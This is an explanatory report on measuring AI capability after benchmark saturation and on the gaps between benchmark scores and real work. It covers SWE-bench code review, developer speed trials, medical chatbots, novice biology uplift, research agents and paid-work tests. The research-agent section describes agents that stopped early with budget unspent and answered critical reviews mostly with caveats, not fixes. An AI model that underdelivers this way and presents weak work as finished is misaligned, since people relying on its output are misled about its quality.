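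### Comparing solutions after models stop failing

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, as on the ARC grid puzzles. The models' *transcripts*, the full records of how they reached their answers, may still differ. For example, one model may find the bug in a program immediately, while another tries six other things first.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these differences predict success on harder problems. The team grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each period, they took the problems that the previous period's three best models had all solved, and used only correct solutions to those problems to try to predict the new models' ability on the remaining, harder ones.

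The best method had a language model compare two models' solutions to the same problem and judge which model was more capable. It used comparisons among the earlier models, whose ability on the harder problems was known, to work out how to convert these judgements into an ability estimate. It then applied the same conversion to comparisons with a new model.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one gave an error of 1.37, 5.3 times as much. That baseline was easy to beat because models had been improving steadily, so the average of the previous half-year was usually too low. The team did not compare its method with simply extending the trend. In coding, the typical error was about 0.4 units, which is large given that the models of early 2026 spanned only about one unit, so the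 method may be better at recognising a new generation of models than at ranking the models within it.

It failed badly at an important moment in early 2025, when developers released many of the first open models that reason at length before answering. Judges chosen from the models of late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. For three new models without such reasoning, the judgements were about as accurate as usual. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it remained large. A forecaster in 2025 would have had no warning from failures on the old problems.

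The team also used transcripts from one field to predict ability in another. In the coding and cybersecurity problems, models mostly work as *agents*, taking many steps and using tools such as a command line, while the mathematics and science problems require only an answer. The table gives the mean squared errors of these predictions.

| Ability predicted | Average of earlier models | Transcripts from the same field | Transcripts from other fields |
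|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 from cybersecurity, 1.59 from science, 2.52 from mathematics |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 from coding, 0.94 from science, 1.16 from mathematics |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 from coding or cybersecurity |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 from coding or cybersecurity |

Transcripts of agentic work predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those fields did. But mathematics and science transcripts predicted ability in coding and cybersecurity no better, statistically, than the average of earlier models did.

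One possible reason is that an agent has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, which also matters in mathematics, while a short mathematical solution shows little about how a model would handle a long task. But coding and cybersecurity also both involve programming, and their transcripts contain tool use that the others lack. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The exact sizes of the errors are also uncertain, because each period had only eight new models.

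To predict a model's mathematical ability from its coding transcripts, the team also needed earlier models' results in mathematics, which it used to convert the judgements into estimates of mathematical ability. To predict success on invoices in the same way, a company would first have to test seven or eight earlier models on its own invoices.

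## Comparing benchmark results with results in real work

Most of the forecasts described so far were of scores on other tests, but a company that checks invoices cares about what happens when it uses a model for that work. Since 2025 several teams have measured this more directly, by asking professionals to judge a model's output or by comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one. In most of these studies, the results were worse than benchmark scores had suggested.

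### What changes between a test and a job

Suppose each item in an invoice benchmark contains an invoice and the matching order, and the model has to say whether the amounts agree. A clerk doing the same check also has to find the order, ask the supplier why a price has changed, and know which small differences the firm accepts. A mistake by the clerk may turn up weeks later in someone else's accounts.

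Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee adds that we struggle to judge human workers in the same situations. Long tasks are also expensive to include in a test. METR pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

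Predicting performance in real work from test results is harder for general-purpose models than for models built for one task. A bank that builds a program to predict whether borrowers will repay can test it on past loans whose outcomes it knows, so the test closely resembles the job. A language model is used for many tasks, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning instead. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls the relationship between those capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous".

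### Three explanations of a gap

Suppose a model scores 95% on the invoice benchmark, but the company's clerks make as many mistakes with it as without it. There are three likely reasons:

- The model lacks an ability that the job requires, such as noticing that two suppliers are the same firm under different names.
- The benchmark measured something narrower than the job. It may have checked whether the model spotted a wrong amount, but not whether its note to the supplier made sense.
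- The clerks used the model poorly, for example by pasting in only half of each invoice.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and a narrow benchmark is often the reason nobody noticed a missing ability. The company can still learn a lot by changing one thing at a time. If the model does well on the same invoices without the clerks, the problem is how the clerks and the model work together. If an accountant regrades the model's benchmark answers by the company's own standards and fails many of them, the benchmark's scoring was too narrow. If the model keeps failing with complete information, clear instructions and a chance to correct its work, it probably lacks the ability.

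### Code that passes the tests

An open-source software project publishes its code, and outsiders can propose changes, called *pull requests*. The project's *maintainers* read each one and decide whether to *merge* it (add it to the project). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from such projects. Its scoring program counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of automatic tests, whether or not a maintainer would accept the code.

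For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time. That roughly fits its time horizon of about an hour, since the tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. METR staff then read 15 submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

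The code was still of some use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. But this estimate is based on only four submissions, and the people who estimated the repair times had not written the original code.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with better evidence. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR's published figures imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests, while maintainers would have merged only about 23%.

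Part of that difference comes from the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which reduced the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject acceptable code from a model as from a person.

The tests and the maintainers evaluated the same code, so poor use of the model can't explain why the results differ. The tests checked less than maintainers do. The study doesn't show that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' higher standard, because each had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, some of the rejected code did not properly solve the original problem,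 which is harder to attribute to a project's style preferences.

It is also uncertain whether the gap is growing. The share of code that maintainers would merge rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year, than the share that passed the tests, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

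Automatic tests can also make a benchmark underrate a model. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change and they may reject a different solution that works. METR found little of this in its own sample. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and for only one of those problems did they find a valid solution.

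### Whether AI made developers faster

Most developers use AI models as assistants, so the quality of the code a model writes alone is only part of its value to them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance, run for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming in the first half of 2025.

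The team estimated the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1

where E is the average over tasks, adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +0.19, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in machine learning and economics had predicted savings of 38% and 39%.

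Earlier experiments had found that AI assistance sped up programming. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, the speedup was 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program that is probably common in training data. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code.

The team examined 21 possible reasons why AI had slowed developers down and found evidence for five. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and they said it did worse in large, complex projects. The model also did not use unwritten knowledge about the project, which a self-contained benchmark problem doesn't require. The developers knew their projects so well that the model had little to add. They were also too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it on tasks they could have done faster without it.

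The trial therefore gives some support to all three explanations of a gap, but it can't show how much each contributed. Inexperience with the tool seems a weaker explanation, since developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount. The evidence for individual causes is weak because it comes from dividing an already small trial into smaller groups.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

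| Developers | Period | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates in the table. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some developers from taking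 part.

AI probably went from slowing programmers down to speeding them up within about a year, but the size of the change is unknown. Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a general fact is extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to much stronger models.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the same language models with and without a human user. In the study, 1,298 adults in Britain read descriptions of medical problems. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. One group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The others each talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are now old.

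The team also gave the full descriptions directly to each model, without a human user. The table shows how often a model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full description | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The group without a model did better, with 1.76 times the odds of identifying one. The conversations with the model lowered success in two ways. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. And when the model did mention the right condition, many participants left it out of their answer.

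The models had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain that gap. Missing knowledge explains more of the results on what to do, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the group without a model.

The participants may not be solely responsible for the remaining failures. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and people without medical training had to choose among them. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Poor use by people would produce these results, but so would a model's failure to ask, as a doctor would, about symptoms that a patient hasn't mentioned. Medical training may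 not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model barely outperformed doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

Standard tests did little to predict how well people would do with a model's help. The team picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. This resembles the broken chain in Reynolds's law firm example, because the model's answer and the user's decision are separate steps. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients didn't help much with prediction either. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

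The participants imagined an illness from a written description. Someone who is actually ill can notice more symptoms but may also be frightened, so success rates could be higher or lower outside the study.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Leading models have outperformed experts on several written tests of biology, and governments worry that these models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with real laboratory work. They assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The participants worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instruction from staff. The researchers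 mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The team had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% and 18.8% would succeed, respectively. With so few successes, the difference between the groups means almost nothing, and the trial could not detect a moderate effect.

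The team later combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantities of genetic material. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but a smaller benefit remains plausible.

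A second experiment gave beginners similar help on computer-based tests. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is an increase of about three and a half times, the better figure to compare with Hong's 1.42. The paper describes beginners with a model as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. These beginners often came close to the model's own score or beat it. They gained nothing on one test, which required long written answers about virology.

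So beginners can use models well on some biology tests, which makes a general inability to use them an unlikely reason for the disappointing laboratory results. The physical work could explain the difference. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells. But the two experiments also used different people and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

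Hong and colleagues also found signs of the other explanations. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which shows a lack of ability. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, which suggests that they missed some of the models' uses. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures.

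Of these studies, the second experiment comes closest to showing people get more out of a model than one would expect from its own score. But the beginners were answering test questions, so the experiment doesn't show a model doing better in real work than on a benchmark.

### Research without a fixed target

AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a measurable target, such as making a small language model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on questions without such a target. The questions were the central ones in two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to find an answer and write a paper, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing resources for experiments. The researchers,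 who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They also used less than half of the model budget and finished hours early, although the papers did not meet their own standard.

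Unlike the models in METR's code review, these agents received feedback. Kirgis and colleagues told them to get reviews from other AI systems, which pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later found. Through dozens of revisions, no AI review recommended accepting either paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours.

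This is stronger evidence of a missing ability than the other cases. The result did not depend on how a human used the model, and the agents had time, money and criticism to work with. A poor harness is also a less likely explanation, because the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. The success on measurable targets was real, but it did not require judging which evidence would settle a question or when to start again.

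The study covers only two questions. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. In experiments at NeurIPS, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores as low as these are less open to doubt. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the same failures may not persist in them.

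### Two samples of paid work

In autumn 2025, two organisations tried to build tests from a broad range of paid work, and their first results looked contradictory. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of cases, and GPT-5's in about 40%.

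The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on fewer than 2%.

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of tasks that produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and it supplies the background files. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture, video and game design, and half of its projects took the freelancers more than 11 hours. Many of these projects require specialised software and several kinds of file. An agent that writes a good report may be unable to check how a video looks.

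Scoring also affects the results, although both tests compare a model's work with a professional's. A GDPval judge can prefer a clear report despite a small omission, but a freelance client who ordered a complete set of drawings will reject it if one is missing or a file won't open. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent does each one acceptably 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole project only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If judges marked the parts separately, the same agent would average 70%.

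Neither percentage measures how much of a job AI can do. The occupations in GDPval involve much more than producing a document from clear instructions, and the freelance projects leave out most ordinary office work. In both tests, the model submits its work once, so it cannot ask the client a question or make changes after a complaint. The results date from 2025, and the leading models have improved a lot since.

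Later versions of such tests can bring back the problem of automatic scoring. In GDPval-AA, run by the company Artificial Analysis, a language model compares the pieces of work instead of the professionals. METR suspects that people who read GDPval-AA scores as a measure of usefulness at work will make the same mistake as with SWE-bench Verified. The company with the invoices could check the automatic scores by having its own accountants mark a sample of the same answers.
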